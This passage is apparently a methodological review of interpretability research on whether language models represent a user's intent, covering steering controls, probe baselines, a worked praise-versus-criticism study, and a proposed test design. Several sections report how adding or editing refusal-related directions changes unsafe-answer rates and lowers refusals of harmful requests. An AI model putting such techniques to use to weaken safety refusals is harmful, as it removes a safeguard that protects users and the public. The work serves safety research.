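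As with probes, researchers should choose the layer and strength using data outside the test set. Wu and colleagues chose both on some concepts and tested on others, and every Qwen3 model did best about 80% of the way through its layers. With these settings, 71% to 100% of concepts passed their tests, compared with 25% to 88% when the layer and strength were picked by hand. But they measured the probability of words such as "Paris" and "Eiffel", which a vector added late in the network can raise fairly directly. A study of intent that chose its layer this way might find only a direction that makes suspicious words more likely.

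The interpretation also depends on which tokens the researcher steers. If the researcher adds the direction only at the request tokens, it can affect the reply only through attention, much as the user's own words do. Adding it at the reply tokens as well can directly influence each word as the model writes it, which makes it harder to rule out a change of tone as the explanation.

### Random controls, doses and coherence

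The basic control is a set of random directions of the same length, as in Reblitz-Richardson's re-test of the harm direction. Kocielnik and colleagues used eight per model and counted an effect only if it lay more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average random effect. They call these controls norm-matched, but their formula scales each direction by the spread along it, which equalizes standard deviations but not necessarily lengths. Running both kinds of control would show whether the difference matters.

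Random directions are a weak control because most of them have little relation to anything in the data. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) also uses shuffled-label controls, which compute a direction from the same activations in the same way after shuffling the labels. Researchers should also test both adding and subtracting the direction, because *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports directions in attention heads that align with examples of a concept but suppress the concept when added.

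Repeating the test at several strengths produces a dose-response curve. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the effect rose, peaked at a low or intermediate strength and then fell as the text deteriorated. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found a similar curve when they added a refusal direction to Mistral-7B on harmful prompts that it usually answered. The rate of unsafe answers fell from 97% to 15% at strength 2, then rose to 78% at strength 3 and 87% at strength 4. Only 40% of replies were coherent at strength 4, but 89% were coherent at strength 3, so incoherence can't explain the whole reversal. Someone who had tried only strength 3 would have concluded that the direction had little to do with refusal.

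The coherence check in that experiment rejected replies with too many repeated word pairs or one very frequent word. Without such a check, a count that treats every reply except a refusal as compliance will include broken text. Bosco and Srinivasan found that this check and another based on single tokens gave the same result on 88% of 750 replies. Neither would detect fluent text that ignores the question. *From Stories to Features* (2026) therefore has a model give each reply separate grades from 0 to 2 for relevance, fluency and expressing the concept, and combines them with a harmonic mean. Grades of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 1.33.

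Damage from steering may not show up in short replies. Bosco and Srinivasan chose a steering strength that kept Falcon-Mamba-7B's replies coherent over 64 tokens, but when they let the model write 256 tokens, only about one reply in ten passed the coherence check.

Automated counts of refusals can also be inaccurate. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 50 replies from a reasoning model. A search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" found 36% of the refusals, while a safety classifier found 84%.

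### Why a refusal doesn't identify the direction

A direction that passes all these checks and reliably makes the model refuse an ordinary request could encode malicious intent, a dangerous topic, harmfulness, the decision to refuse or just a stern tone. In the toy example, if each unit of intent and each unit of topic raises the refusal logit by 3, adding (1, 0) and adding (0, 1) have the same effect on refusals.

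Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general version of this argument. For a small push, the change in the outputs is approximately

Δo ≈ αJv

where J is a matrix that records how strongly each output responds to each number in the activation. If u is a vector for which Ju = 0, then v + u has the same effect as v. Whenever such a u exists, infinitely many directions fit the same behaviour.

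Their experiments support this less firmly than the algebra does. They added random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to steering vectors for traits such as politeness and found negligible changes in most cases. But their steering vectors are raw differences in means, which may be much longer than 1, so the additions may barely have changed them. They also found that vectors from two extraction methods had similar effects despite cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, but this would also happen if both vectors had very little effect.

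More outputs reduce the ambiguity, because each one adds a row to J that the rival directions must also match. If the researcher asks the model what the user wants, and the answer depends only on the first number in the toy example, (1, 0) changes it and (0, 1) doesn't. For a direction that represents one property and nothing else, the main possibilities predict roughly the following on a harmless request that the model would normally answer:

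| Property added | "What does this user want?" | "What is this request about?" | "Could a full answer cause harm?" | Detail in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious intent | A hostile purpose | Same subject | Little change | Perhaps less, with more caution |
| Dangerous topic | May mention the new subject | A dangerous subject | Yes | May drift to the new subject |
| Harmfulness | Same purpose | Same subject | Yes | Less on steps that seem risky |
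| Refusal | Declines or evades | Declines or evades | Declines or evades | Little or none |
| Stern tone | Same purpose, colder wording | Same subject | Same answer | Same steps, colder wording |

Zhao and colleagues used a question about harm to separate harm from refusal, and that question covers one of these columns. An open question about the user's aim tests intent better than a yes-or-no question, because a direction that only makes "yes" more likely can't make the model name a specific purpose. For the last column, the researcher can use one fixed task, such as whittling a tent peg, and count the usable steps in the answer at a steering strength low enough that the model still answers. A drop in detail is weak evidence by itself, since several properties can cause it, but it shows whether a changed answer about the user also affects how the model treats the user.

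Steering can change what a model reports without changing what it does. Kocielnik and colleagues steered four chat models towards risk-taking, then gave them personality and risk questionnaires and two gambling games. Directions computed from descriptions of risk-loving people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed play in none of the 40 corresponding combinations for the games. Directions computed from the models' own choices in the games did roughly the reverse. The questionnaires are about the model itself, not a user, so the result doesn't transfer directly to user intent. But it suggests that an intent study should measure both what the model reports about the user and what it then does.

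### Directions built from surface contrasts

In one game, the model states in advance how many of 32 face-down cards it would turn over, a few of which wipe out the round's winnings. In the other, it states how many times it would pump a balloon that may burst. A direction derived from an instruction such as "Take maximum risks" increased risky play in both games, which looks like evidence that the model represents risk internally.

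But the same instruction is to flip as many cards as possible, so the direction might represent large quantities. To check, Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve more directions from surface contrasts. One came from "Always turn over many cards" and "Always turn over few cards", and another from the equivalent instructions about pumps. Others came from bare numbers, task vocabulary and the format of a rating scale.

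The direction for many cards moved play in the card game about one and a half times as much as the direction from the risk instruction (2.9 against 1.9). In the balloon game, the direction for many pumps moved play nearly three times as much as the risk direction (1.5 against 0.55). Neither contrast mentions risk. A direction from sentences that changed only the objects, from cards to boxes, had no more effect than random directions, so the important cue was quantity, not card-game vocabulary.

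They then removed the surface directions from each steering vector before adding it:

v′ = v − Σ (v · q̂ᵢ) q̂ᵢ

where the q̂ᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the twelve surface directions. Vectors from task instructions kept only about 32% of their effect on play, and what remained did not exceed the random controls at any dose. Vectors from the models' own choices kept 74%. Even those don't seem to represent a general taste for risk, because they retained only 7% of their effect when used in the other game.

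A vector's overlap with a surface direction can matter to its effect even when their cosine similarity is low. In one comparison, removing the overlap shortened the task-instruction vectors by only 5% but reduced their effect by 59%.

Removing quantity may also remove part of a genuine representation of risk, because players in these games take risks by turning over more cards. A game in which the risky choice is the smaller number would separate quantity from risk.

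An intent study has the same problem, and it is probably worse. Steering with a direction that captures only violent verbs might increase refusals and even elicit hostile answers about the user. The study needs control directions from innocent requests that differ only in the verb, such as "kill a computer process" and "stop a computer process". It also needs control directions for politeness, for whether the request states a reason, and for any other cue that the pairs leave uncontrolled. If a control direction steers as well as the intent direction, or if removing the control direction eliminates the effect, the original result is poor evidence of intent.

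An instruction to pick large numbers also moved scores on the personality questionnaire about as much as some descriptions of risk-takers did. If a researcher asks the model to rate the user's malice from 1 to 7, a direction for large numbers could raise the rating without changing what the model infers about the user. Reversing the scale for half of the questions would expose this.

### Where the direction comes from and where it goes

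Most of the directions discussed so far come from the residual stream. Bosco and Srinivasan compared this with measuring the fresh output of a block just before the model adds it to the stream. They used Mistral-7B, a transformer, and Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which carries information between tokens in a running state instead of using attention. With the same absolute strength in all three conditions for a model, the rates of unsafe answers on 100 harmful prompts were:

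| Direction estimated from | Direction added to | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block output | Block output | 6% | 15% |
| Block output | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

The results depended heavily on where the direction was estimated, but little on where it was added. The 100% unsafe rate overstates how often the model gave harmful help, because adding the direction made the output repetitive and the automated judge counted repetitive text as unsafe.

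The two figures for Falcon-Mamba match because its block adds a single output m to the stream, and x + (m + αv) is the same as (x + m) + αv. The evidence that location is unimportant therefore comes only from Mistral, where the 95% intervals overlap at this strength but the two locations can give different results at other strengths. The residual-stream direction, which failed here, did work in a narrow range of weaker pushes.

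If steering with an intent direction fails, the direction may have been poorly estimated. Researchers should estimate it again from the outputs of individual blocks before concluding that the model doesn't use intent. They still need matched data to get a cleaner estimate. Bosco and Srinivasan fitted their refusal direction on harmful requests and Alpaca instructions, so differences in topic and wording could contribute to the direction wherever they measured it.

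### Models that reason in writing

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, which is a second obstacle to steering. Yang and colleagues steered one such model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, on 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. Steering changed the outcome much less often when the original reasoning was kept than when the model wrote new reasoning under steering. The new reasoning also kept part of its effect after the steering stopped.

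A likely explanation is that the model processes its own reasoning like any other text. If the reasoning already describes the request as dangerous, the model can recover that conclusion through attention at later tokens, even when steering pushes against it. Yang and colleagues did not test which sentences in the reasoning had this effect, and they studied only one model.

Steering's effect on the model's written reasoning can also be measured. If the reasoning begins by describing what the user is trying to do, steering with an intent direction should change that description before it changes the decision. The rest of the reply may then follow from the changed reasoning rather than directly from the steering. Comparing steered runs with unsteered runs that contain the same reasoning would separate the two effects.

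### When topic-matched directions do little

Matching requests on topic should make a direction more specific, but it may also weaken the direction's effect on behaviour. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026) found that, in one small model, directions from topic-matched contrasts were purer but had little effect on behaviour. Such a result can be interpreted in at least three ways.

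The unmatched direction may have worked partly through topic. In the toy example it is (1, 3), so if dangerous subjects raise refusals by themselves, most of its effect could come from the topic component, 3. The matched direction would then have a weak effect because intent contributes little to refusal. One way to test this is to compute a direction from two sets of benign requests, one on dangerous subjects and one on safe subjects. If that direction affects refusals almost as much as the unmatched one, topic is a good explanation.

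The matched estimate may also be too small or too noisy. The matched difference (1, 0) has length 1 and the unmatched one has length 3.2, so steering with the raw vectors gives the matched direction a much weaker push. Rescaling corrects the length but not the noise. If each pair's difference is a true shift of length δ plus unrelated noise of length N, the average over n pairs has a cosine with the true shift of about

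δ / √(δ² + N²/n)

With N = 10 and 25 pairs, this is 0.45 for the matched direction and 0.85 for the unmatched one. The matched direction needs about 250 pairs to reach 0.85. The agreement between individual pairs is therefore worth reporting. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* finds that this agreement correlates with every measure of steering success it uses.

Finally, the matched sets may not have isolated intent. A model may represent anyone who asks about explosives as somewhat malicious, which would put the benign request at (0.8, 3) instead of (0, 3). Subtracting it from the malicious request would then leave (0.2, 0), removing most of the intent signal along with the topic. The remaining difference might also come from the task or the wording. Asking the model what the user wants in each benign request would show whether it treats the request as benign,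 and using only the pairs where it does would give a fairer test.

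## A worked study: users who want praise and users who want criticism

Harmful intent is hard to isolate because dangerous topics and refusals come with it. Kwon instead compared users who share something they have made and want recognition with users who want a critical evaluation. Both kinds of user can share the same thing, such as a birdhouse, and a model has no reason to refuse either. Kwon carried out the whole procedure on this contrast, from writing the pairs to steering.

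### Sixty objects and sixteen openings

Each message begins with an opening that sets the sender's intent and ends with neutral text such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." One sender who wants praise begins "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one", while one who wants criticism begins "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish". Kwon wrote eight openings for each intent and used them with 60 objects to make 120 messages.

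The main model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Kwon saved its activations just before the reply, reduced each to at most 40 numbers and trained a logistic probe on seven pairs of openings. Kwon then tested the probe on messages that used the eighth pair, and repeated the training and testing so that each pair was left out once. A word-count classifier under the same test was right 48% of the time.

| Layer (of 36) | Probe accuracy | Best accuracy after shuffling the labels |
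|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 18 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 24 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

Accuracy stayed at 0.98 or above through the last layer. Kwon interprets the rise with depth as a sign that the model computes the intent, since a surface cue would be readable in the early layers. In a version where the wording deliberately revealed the label, the probe already scored 1.00 at layer 6. But the rise may only show that attention moves the opening's content to the last token.

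The 120 messages make the evidence look larger than it is. They use only 16 openings, each repeated seven or eight times with a different object, so perfect accuracy means roughly that the probe sorted 16 sentences correctly. The shuffled-label baseline is also weak, because shuffling message by message gives the same opening both labels and leaves a probe little to learn. Swapping the labels of whole openings would be a stricter baseline, and with eight pairs there are only 256 ways to do it, so a researcher could try them all.

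### Is the probe reading the reply or the request?

A probe at this position could be detecting the reply that the model is about to write, but whether that reply offers feedback can't fully explain the probe's 100% accuracy. Qwen-3B offered unwanted feedback to 35% of the senders who wanted recognition, and the models offered feedback to only 63% to 80% of those who asked for it. A classifier based only on whether the reply would offer feedback would therefore be right at most (65 + 80) / 2 ≈ 73% of the time. The probe might still use a subtler feature of the planned reply, such as a warmer tone.

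The openings also differ in whether they make a request, because "Be blunt" is an instruction and "I'm proud of this one" isn't. Kwon wrote a second set in which the senders who want recognition also make a request, such as "please just celebrate this with me". Probes on four models scored 0.89 to 1.00 on these messages, and word counts scored 0.69. The presence of a request can't explain the probes' scores. However, neither set removes both cues, since the first leaves the request and the second leaves some vocabulary. Training the probe on one set and testing it on the other would have been a better check.

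Kwon has no text baseline that captures similarity of meaning between words. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a study of ten emotions, includes one built from the model's initial token vectors. That baseline scored 54.5%, almost the same as word counts (54.6%), while the best probe scored 63.6%. The same baseline would be more informative for Kwon's messages, because a withheld opening shares meanings but few words with the other openings. Token vectors could therefore succeed where word counts fail.

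The probe scored 0.99 on the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the distinction exists before chat training. This is plausible because information about what the writer wants helps a model predict text. The result doesn't settle what the distinction is about, however. Probes for harmful requests also carry over from base models, according to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, and those probes respond partly to how dangerous a request sounds.

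### When the sender doesn't say

In a harder version, the opening only hints at the wish, by mentioning a portfolio or a birthday present for the sender's mother. Probes on six models recovered the intended label with 0.87 to 0.95 accuracy, compared with 0.65 for word counts. A probe trained only on stated wishes also correctly classified all 23 messages that Kwon had written freely, including one in which somebody six months sober wanted to tell someone.

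Messages about birthday presents are warmer than messages about portfolios, so Kwon also wrote messages in which warmth and intent vary separately. Probes trained on the warm messages scored 0.83 on the neutral ones in Qwen-3B and 0.63 in Llama-8B, where guessing gives 0.50. Probes trained on the neutral messages scored 0.75 to 0.80 on the warm ones. Kwon concludes that the probe detects intent and not warmth, and notes that the directions for intent and warmth are nearly perpendicular (cosines of 0.08 to 0.16). The Qwen result supports this reasonably well. In Llama, much of what the probe learned from the warm messages did not apply to the neutral ones, so at least part of what it learned was something other than what the sender wanted.

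Kwon also compared people who want a difficulty heard with people who want it solved, again without having them say which they wanted. Accuracy was 0.57 for word counts and 0.71 to 0.86 for the probes. The main result is therefore less likely to depend on something peculiar to praise and criticism, though accuracy was a good deal lower here.

### Replies before and after steering

Kwon counts a reply as respecting the user's wish for recognition if it acknowledges the work without offering feedback, and uses a list of phrases to detect such offers. Three raters, including Kwon, labelled 60 replies without knowing which came from steered runs. The results from the phrase list matched the raters' majority label for 88% of the replies.

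In this task, the sender writes "here it is", but the message contains no birdhouse or story. One of the default replies that Kwon counts as a failure offers to read the short story and comment on it if the sender shares it. Some such offers may be reactions to the missing attachment, which makes them weak evidence of whether the model used the sender's wish.

Steering towards recognition gave the following results on 60 messages, with replies of 40 tokens:

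| Model | Layer steered | Wish honoured by default | Wish honoured when steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30 of 36 | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 of 28 | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 of 32 | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41 of 48 | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 22 of 32 | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 22 of 32 | 93% | 96% |

The probe was perfect in all six models, but only the first three had a large gap between what the probe could detect and what the model did. Qwen2.5-32B, which Kwon probed but did not steer, honoured the wish 78% of the time. In Qwen-3B, an explicit instruction in the system prompt worked about as well as steering (93%), while a vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the rate to 45%.

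The 98% rate came from a very large push. Kwon's full dose adds a vector equal in length to the layer's average activation, which turns an activation by about 45 degrees if the two are perpendicular. At half that dose the rate was 82%, and at one and a half times the dose the text broke down. Sadeghi and Becker made their main comparisons at a fixed level of side effect, the level produced by a push a tenth of the relative size of Kwon's full dose, or a hundredth in Gemma.

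### The search for a layer

The standard recipe failed. The difference in means at layer 24, where the probe was best, did not steer Qwen-3B in the right direction and tended to increase unwanted feedback. Kwon then changed two things at once, using the logistic probe's direction and searching the layers for one where steering worked. Kwon lists the other two combinations as untested, but a later sweep across layers appears to include one of them, since the described procedure uses the logistic direction at every layer:

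| Direction | Layer 24 | Layer 28 or 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Failed | Not tested |
| Logistic probe | 67%, against 65% by default | 98% to 100% |

If this reading is right, changing the direction was not enough without also moving to the later layer. The difference in means might have worked at that layer too. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference in means in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept that Sadeghi and Becker tested. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. Kwon's statement that only the logistic direction steers therefore goes beyond the evidence.

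For two models, Kwon chose the layer and dose using half of the objects and tested on the other half. Honouring rose from 70% to 100% in Qwen-3B and from 53% to 87% in Llama-8B. The other four models were not tested on held-out objects. Both halves also contain the same openings, so the split doesn't test new wording.

Kwon interprets the distance between the layers as a delay between representing the intent and using it. The evidence for this is much stronger in Qwen-3B than in Llama-8B. In Llama, the probe scored 0.99 at layer 10, and steering there already raised honouring from 57% to 77%. Kwon treats this as no recovery because the two confidence intervals overlap, but intervals can overlap even when the rates differ. Even if the two sets of 60 replies were independent, the difference would be about 2.4 standard errors.

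The best layer for probing often differs from the best layer for steering, even for properties that have little to do with ignored wishes. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) probed and steered emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Their probe worked best at the last layer, where steering towards joy did no better than a random push. Steering worked best several layers earlier, the reverse of the order Kwon found. (Their headline 26-fold gap exaggerates the difference because it compares steering at one layer with steering at four.) Kwon acknowledges that the study has no comparison with an intent the model does act on. Without one, the gap between Kwon's best probing and steering layers can't be taken to show where the model discards the sender's wish.

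A push at layer 24 may fail simply because it changes only the last position, and later layers can still attend to the unchanged opening. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that a push along probe weights at a single layer faded within a few layers, while the effect of pushing at a range of layers reached the output. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, found something similar for a conversation partner's expertise, as inferred by an 80-layer Llama model. Expertise was easiest to decode at layer 8, but adding the difference between two levels of expertise there moved a score at the last layer by only 1% of the full gap, compared with 86% at layer 36. A late change has fewer layers in which to fade, so some of the difference between layers 8 and 36 would arise for almost any property.

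In this study, "located" can mean two different things: where information about the sender is available, or where steering changes the reply. Information that distinguishes the two kinds of sender is available at the last position through the second half of Qwen-3B, including the layer where steering works. The search picked out the layers at which strong steering changes whether the model offers feedback. Neither result identifies where the model works out what the sender wants. Kwon also removed late attention heads one at a time, and the best removal corrected only one reply in 16. Kwon is suitably careful in describing the steering vector as closely tied to the representation.

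### Thin margins and null results

The learned direction had only a slightly larger effect than the most effective random directions. On 24 messages, Kwon counted how many more replies offered feedback when steered towards evaluation than when steered towards recognition. The learned direction gave a difference of 14 in Qwen-3B and 16 in Qwen-7B, while the largest differences among 48 random directions of the same length were 13 and 15. Steering this strongly can evidently change the replies a great deal even when the direction has no connection to intent.

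The results also depend on reply length. When Qwen-3B wrote 100 tokens instead of 45, the learned direction's difference fell to 4, well inside the random range. The model acknowledged the work first but then went back to offering feedback. In Llama-8B, the learned direction had the same effect as the random directions at 45 tokens and a larger one at 100 (7 against 3). The Qwen-7B result is more robust. Its effect was just as large after Kwon deleted the first sentence of every reply, so the direction does more than favour openings like "Congratulations".

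Steering towards recognition also reduced criticism when users had asked for it. The share of replies offering criticism fell from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12% in the two Qwen models, and from 68% to 42% in Llama. This drop should occur whether the direction changes the model's representation of what the sender wants or simply suppresses feedback.

Kwon rejects the second explanation mainly because the intent direction is nearly perpendicular to a direction fitted on whether the replies offered feedback (cosines of 0.09 to 0.13). But the angle can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations, given Venkatesh and Kurapath's null-space argument. Asking the steered model what the sender wants would have been a better test.

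The paper reports its failures openly, though it refers readers to a limitations section that it doesn't contain. For users who want a difficulty heard or solved, steering did no better than random directions in the two models with reported figures. Steering produced differences of 6 and 11, while random directions reached 19 and 16. A probe could read this wish too, so a good probe didn't guarantee a direction that steers. Kwon also registered a prediction that models that already follow the wish would align their intent direction more closely with the words that open a reply. Two of the three did, but the third had the lowest alignment of all six models, and Kwon calls the result inconclusive.

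### The sender's aim or the meaning of the opening

The study gives good evidence that when users say whether they want recognition or criticism, these models carry that distinction forward, and that this distinction doesn't depend on repeated words. One person wrote the openings, the freely worded messages and the list of feedback phrases, so other authors' wording might give lower scores. The models have at most 32 billion parameters, and all but one of those that Kwon steered have 8 billion or fewer.

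It is less clear that the probe detects the sender's aim. "I'd rather hear the flaws" states that the speaker wants criticism, so the probe would always give the same label whether it was detecting a summary of the opening or a representation of the sender's goal. The labels would differ if the sender quoted somebody else's wish or withdrew an earlier one. For example, a probe that responds to talk of bluntness would apply the evaluation label to a message that begins "My brother always tells people to be blunt about his work, but I just want to show you mine". Kwon includes no messages like this. The messages with unstated wishes come closer to testing for an aim, because the reader has to infer a hope for praise from a birthday present, but a probe could also succeed on them by separating personal occasions from professional ones.

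### What would carry over to harmful intent

The identical endings, withheld openings and added requests would all work for harmful intent, but topic would be harder to control. Someone who built a birdhouse can ask for praise or criticism without changing the topic, whereas a plan to kill someone is about murder however the user words it. Eight differently worded threats would all be about violence, so a probe that recognized a ninth might be detecting violence rather than intent. Kwon had a milder version of this problem with people who want to vent and people who want solutions. Predictions from word counts reached 79% there, because it is hard to ask to vent without using words about venting.

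Kwon's probe predicted the label far better than the replies did, which is the best argument that the reply doesn't explain the probe's success. Training a model to refuse would remove that argument, because its replies would mostly match the label. Researchers would need many requests that the model wrongly refuses or answers, like those that Zhao and colleagues collected. *SafeDepth* (2026) found 62 among 200 harmful prompts, which the model answered harmfully even though they were on the dangerous side of a probe's boundary at layer 20. This resembles Kwon's gap between recognizing what a user wants and acting on it, but the labels for this probe mark whether a request is harmful, regardless of what its sender wanted.

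*SafeDepth* also reports an experiment with two matched requests. One asks for a tutorial that teaches developers to find and repair weaknesses in a login system, and the other asks for one that teaches attackers to exploit them. Copying the model's internal state from the harmful request into the benign run added a refusal-like preface, but the model still wrote about the benign task. A random replacement of the same size did not add the preface. The requests differ in both what they ask for and who would use it, so the copied state could represent the attack itself, the attackers' purpose or the refusal.

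The largest difference is concealment. Kwon's senders either say what they want or leave honest hints, because they benefit when the model understands them. A malicious user often benefits from hiding their intent, and can replace the revealing sentence with a false one. If a poisoner writes "I'm a nurse and I want to keep my patients safe", a probe that reads the opening will misclassify the intent as protecting patients, and a model that takes the sentence at face value will make the same mistake.

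## A test plan for harmful and benign intent

The methods above could be combined into one study that separates intent from its rivals. What follows is a proposal for that study, not an account of one that somebody has run. It starts from ordinary tasks and changes whose purpose is whose:

- "I want to embarrass our neighbour at her party. My cousin wants to cheer her up. Suggest three songs."
- "My cousin wants to embarrass our neighbour at her party. I want to cheer her up. Suggest three songs."

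The two requests differ only in the user's purpose. They contain the same words the same number of times and ask for the same thing. By the definition used here, a full answer is equally harmless in both cases, and most models would probably give one.

Matching requests by topic alone would not be enough, because their wording can still separate harmful from benign ones. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) reviewed by hand 450 pairs of harmful and legitimate requests, with both requests in a pair on the same topic. Classifiers trained on activations from the main set of 70 pairs had an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs, but one trained only on word counts from the same set reached 0.955. In a further comparison on three models, classifiers that used activations had no measurable advantage over those that used text.

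Probes for user attributes have the same weakness. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) re-examined published probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and social status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. The probes' accuracy was 0.94 to 0.98, but a classifier given only the wording scored 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-played to reveal each attribute, so Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user. Testing for one requires data in which the wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

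### Six rivals and their predictions

The researcher trains a probe on pairs like the one about the party and applies it unchanged to six control sets. Both users in each control pair mean well, so their scores should be about the same if the probe's direction represents the user's intent, and should differ if it represents a rival property instead.

The patching test copies the component along the direction from a donor request into a neutral one that states no purpose, and the steering test adds the direction to the same neutral request. After each, the model answers questions about the user and the request. If a rival is correct, the results should be roughly these:

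| Rival | Control pair | Probe | Patch | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger words | "Kill the weeds" / "clear the weeds" | "Kill" scores higher | "Kill the weeds" works as well as a malicious donor | More refusals or violent words, but no hostile purpose |
| Topic | A question about locks / about lamps | Locks score higher | A harmless question about locks works as well | A different answer about the subject |
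| Harmfulness of the answer | A detailed / general question about one hazard, both for a safety course | The detailed question scores higher | The detailed question works as well | More expected damage, same purpose |
| Refusal | Two wordings of a harmless request, one of which the model refuses | The refused wording scores higher | The refused wording works as well, but only on refusals | The model declines or evades every question |
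| Emotional tone | A furious / cheerful user taking a shelf apart | The furious user scores higher | The furious user works as well | The user sounds upset, but has the same purpose |
| Someone else's purpose | A cousin or fictional character plans something cruel / kind | The cruel plan scores higher | The cousin's plan works as well as the user's own | Somebody means harm, but not clearly the user |

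Each set needs many pairs, and the results should include the average change in score, not just a pass or fail. If malice raises the score by 2.0 and anger alone raises it by 1.5, "intent" is a poor name for the direction, even though malice has the larger effect.

Tone is a serious rival explanation because models may not separate it from intent. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about their users and trained a vector of 128 numbers to reproduce the answers. They then edited the vector in Llama-3.1-8B to make the user seem benign instead of adversarial. Refusals of the same harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%. Random edits and an edit to the user's gender had much weaker effects.

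This comes close to the test needed here, because the request stays fixed while the model's representation of the user changes. But the direction from adversarial to benign was nearly parallel to those from hostile to conversational, from sceptical to trusting and from low to high tolerance of errors (mean cosine 0.91). The edit may have made the user seem friendlier rather than better intentioned, and a gender control can't rule this out. Comparing polite users who have cruel aims with furious users who have harmless ones could separate the two effects, much as Kwon varied intent and warmth independently.

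### Whose purpose it is

The party example guards against confusing the user's purpose with someone else's, but it has a flaw: "I" comes first only in the malicious request. The researcher should therefore write both requests with the sentences in the opposite order as well. A probe could still learn the phrase "I want to embarrass", which a stricter version avoids:

"One of us wants to embarrass our neighbour, and the other wants to cheer her up. I'm the first."

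Changing "first" to "second" makes the user well-meaning. Swapping the two purposes does the same, and making both changes makes the user malicious again. Across the four versions, neither the final word nor the order of the purposes predicts the label on its own. A classifier that adds up evidence from separate words and short phrases therefore performs at chance, so a linear probe that succeeds on new tasks must be using information the model computed by combining them.

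Since this sounds like a puzzle, the set also needs more natural requests. A novelist might describe a character's plan, or someone might ask for help because they fear what a former partner is planning. Each of these should be matched with a request in which the user has the same plan.

Steering can also test attribution. The researcher can ask the model what the user wants and, in a separate run, what the cousin wants. Steering along a direction for the user's intent should change the first answer much more than the second. *Who's asking?* (2024) similarly used a model's activations to elicit separate descriptions of what a person was likely to do and of the nature of the request. The questions should have the same length and format, as David and Fomin's added instructions did, so that any difference in the answers comes from what is asked.

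### Crossing intent with topic

In a crossed design, every topic appears equally often with each intent, so the topic alone can't predict the label. The study could use four sensitive topics, such as locks and medicines, and four everyday ones, such as parties and gardening, with five tasks for each topic. The kind of task should also be balanced across intents, because Uppaal and colleagues found that models were more consistently safe across intents on planning requests than on explanations and troubleshooting.

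Suppose a probe gives these average scores:

| | Malicious user | Well-meaning user |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive topic | 9 | 6 |
| Everyday topic | 4 | 1 |

The effect of intent is the average difference across the rows:

[(9 − 6) + (4 − 1)] / 2 = 3

The effect of topic is the average difference down the columns:

[(9 − 4) + (6 − 1)] / 2 = 5

This probe responds to intent, but more strongly to topic. If the malicious user on an everyday topic scored 1 instead of 4, the average effect of intent would still be 1.5, but all of it would come from sensitive topics, and the probe would miss a malicious request about a party. The study should therefore report the effect separately for each topic.

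The researcher then trains on some topics and tests on others. Garg's reanalysis of probes for true and false statements shows why this helps. A text-only classifier trained on comparisons of numbers was right 49% of the time on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes were right 97% of the time. The probes used information that carried over to the new subject, unlike the classifier's wording cues. A similar gap for intent would be much better evidence than a high score on familiar topics.

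Scoring the harmful request above its benign match doesn't guarantee that a probe has a usable threshold. Schwarz applied probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca to the 70 matched pairs. The probes scored the harmful request higher in 83% to 93% of pairs, but at their original thresholds they flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate requests. The proposed study is meant to find out what the activations contain, so it counts correctly ordered pairs.

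Patching can also test purpose and topic separately, by changing one while keeping the other fixed. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) did this for multiple-choice questions in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, changing either the letter or the content of the correct option. In a related probing test, they reassigned the letters without moving the answers. Just after the last option, the probe still identified the position of the winning answer but not its new letter. Near the reply, it identified the letter instead. The two would have been indistinguishable on ordinary questions, where letter and position always agree.

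*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for locating variables inside models, fixes the partner of each input in advance. The researcher should do the same for each request, and would otherwise be tempted to keep the partners that give the clearest effect.

Revealing the same purpose in different ways also helps. In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models whether an image and text were safe in combination. They changed either one word of the prompt or part of the image. In both cases, patching the changed part worked in earlier layers and patching the last token worked in later ones. An intent study could similarly compare a stated purpose with one that the model must infer from context. If both lead to the same direction and changes of topic don't, the direction is unlikely to depend on a particular wording.

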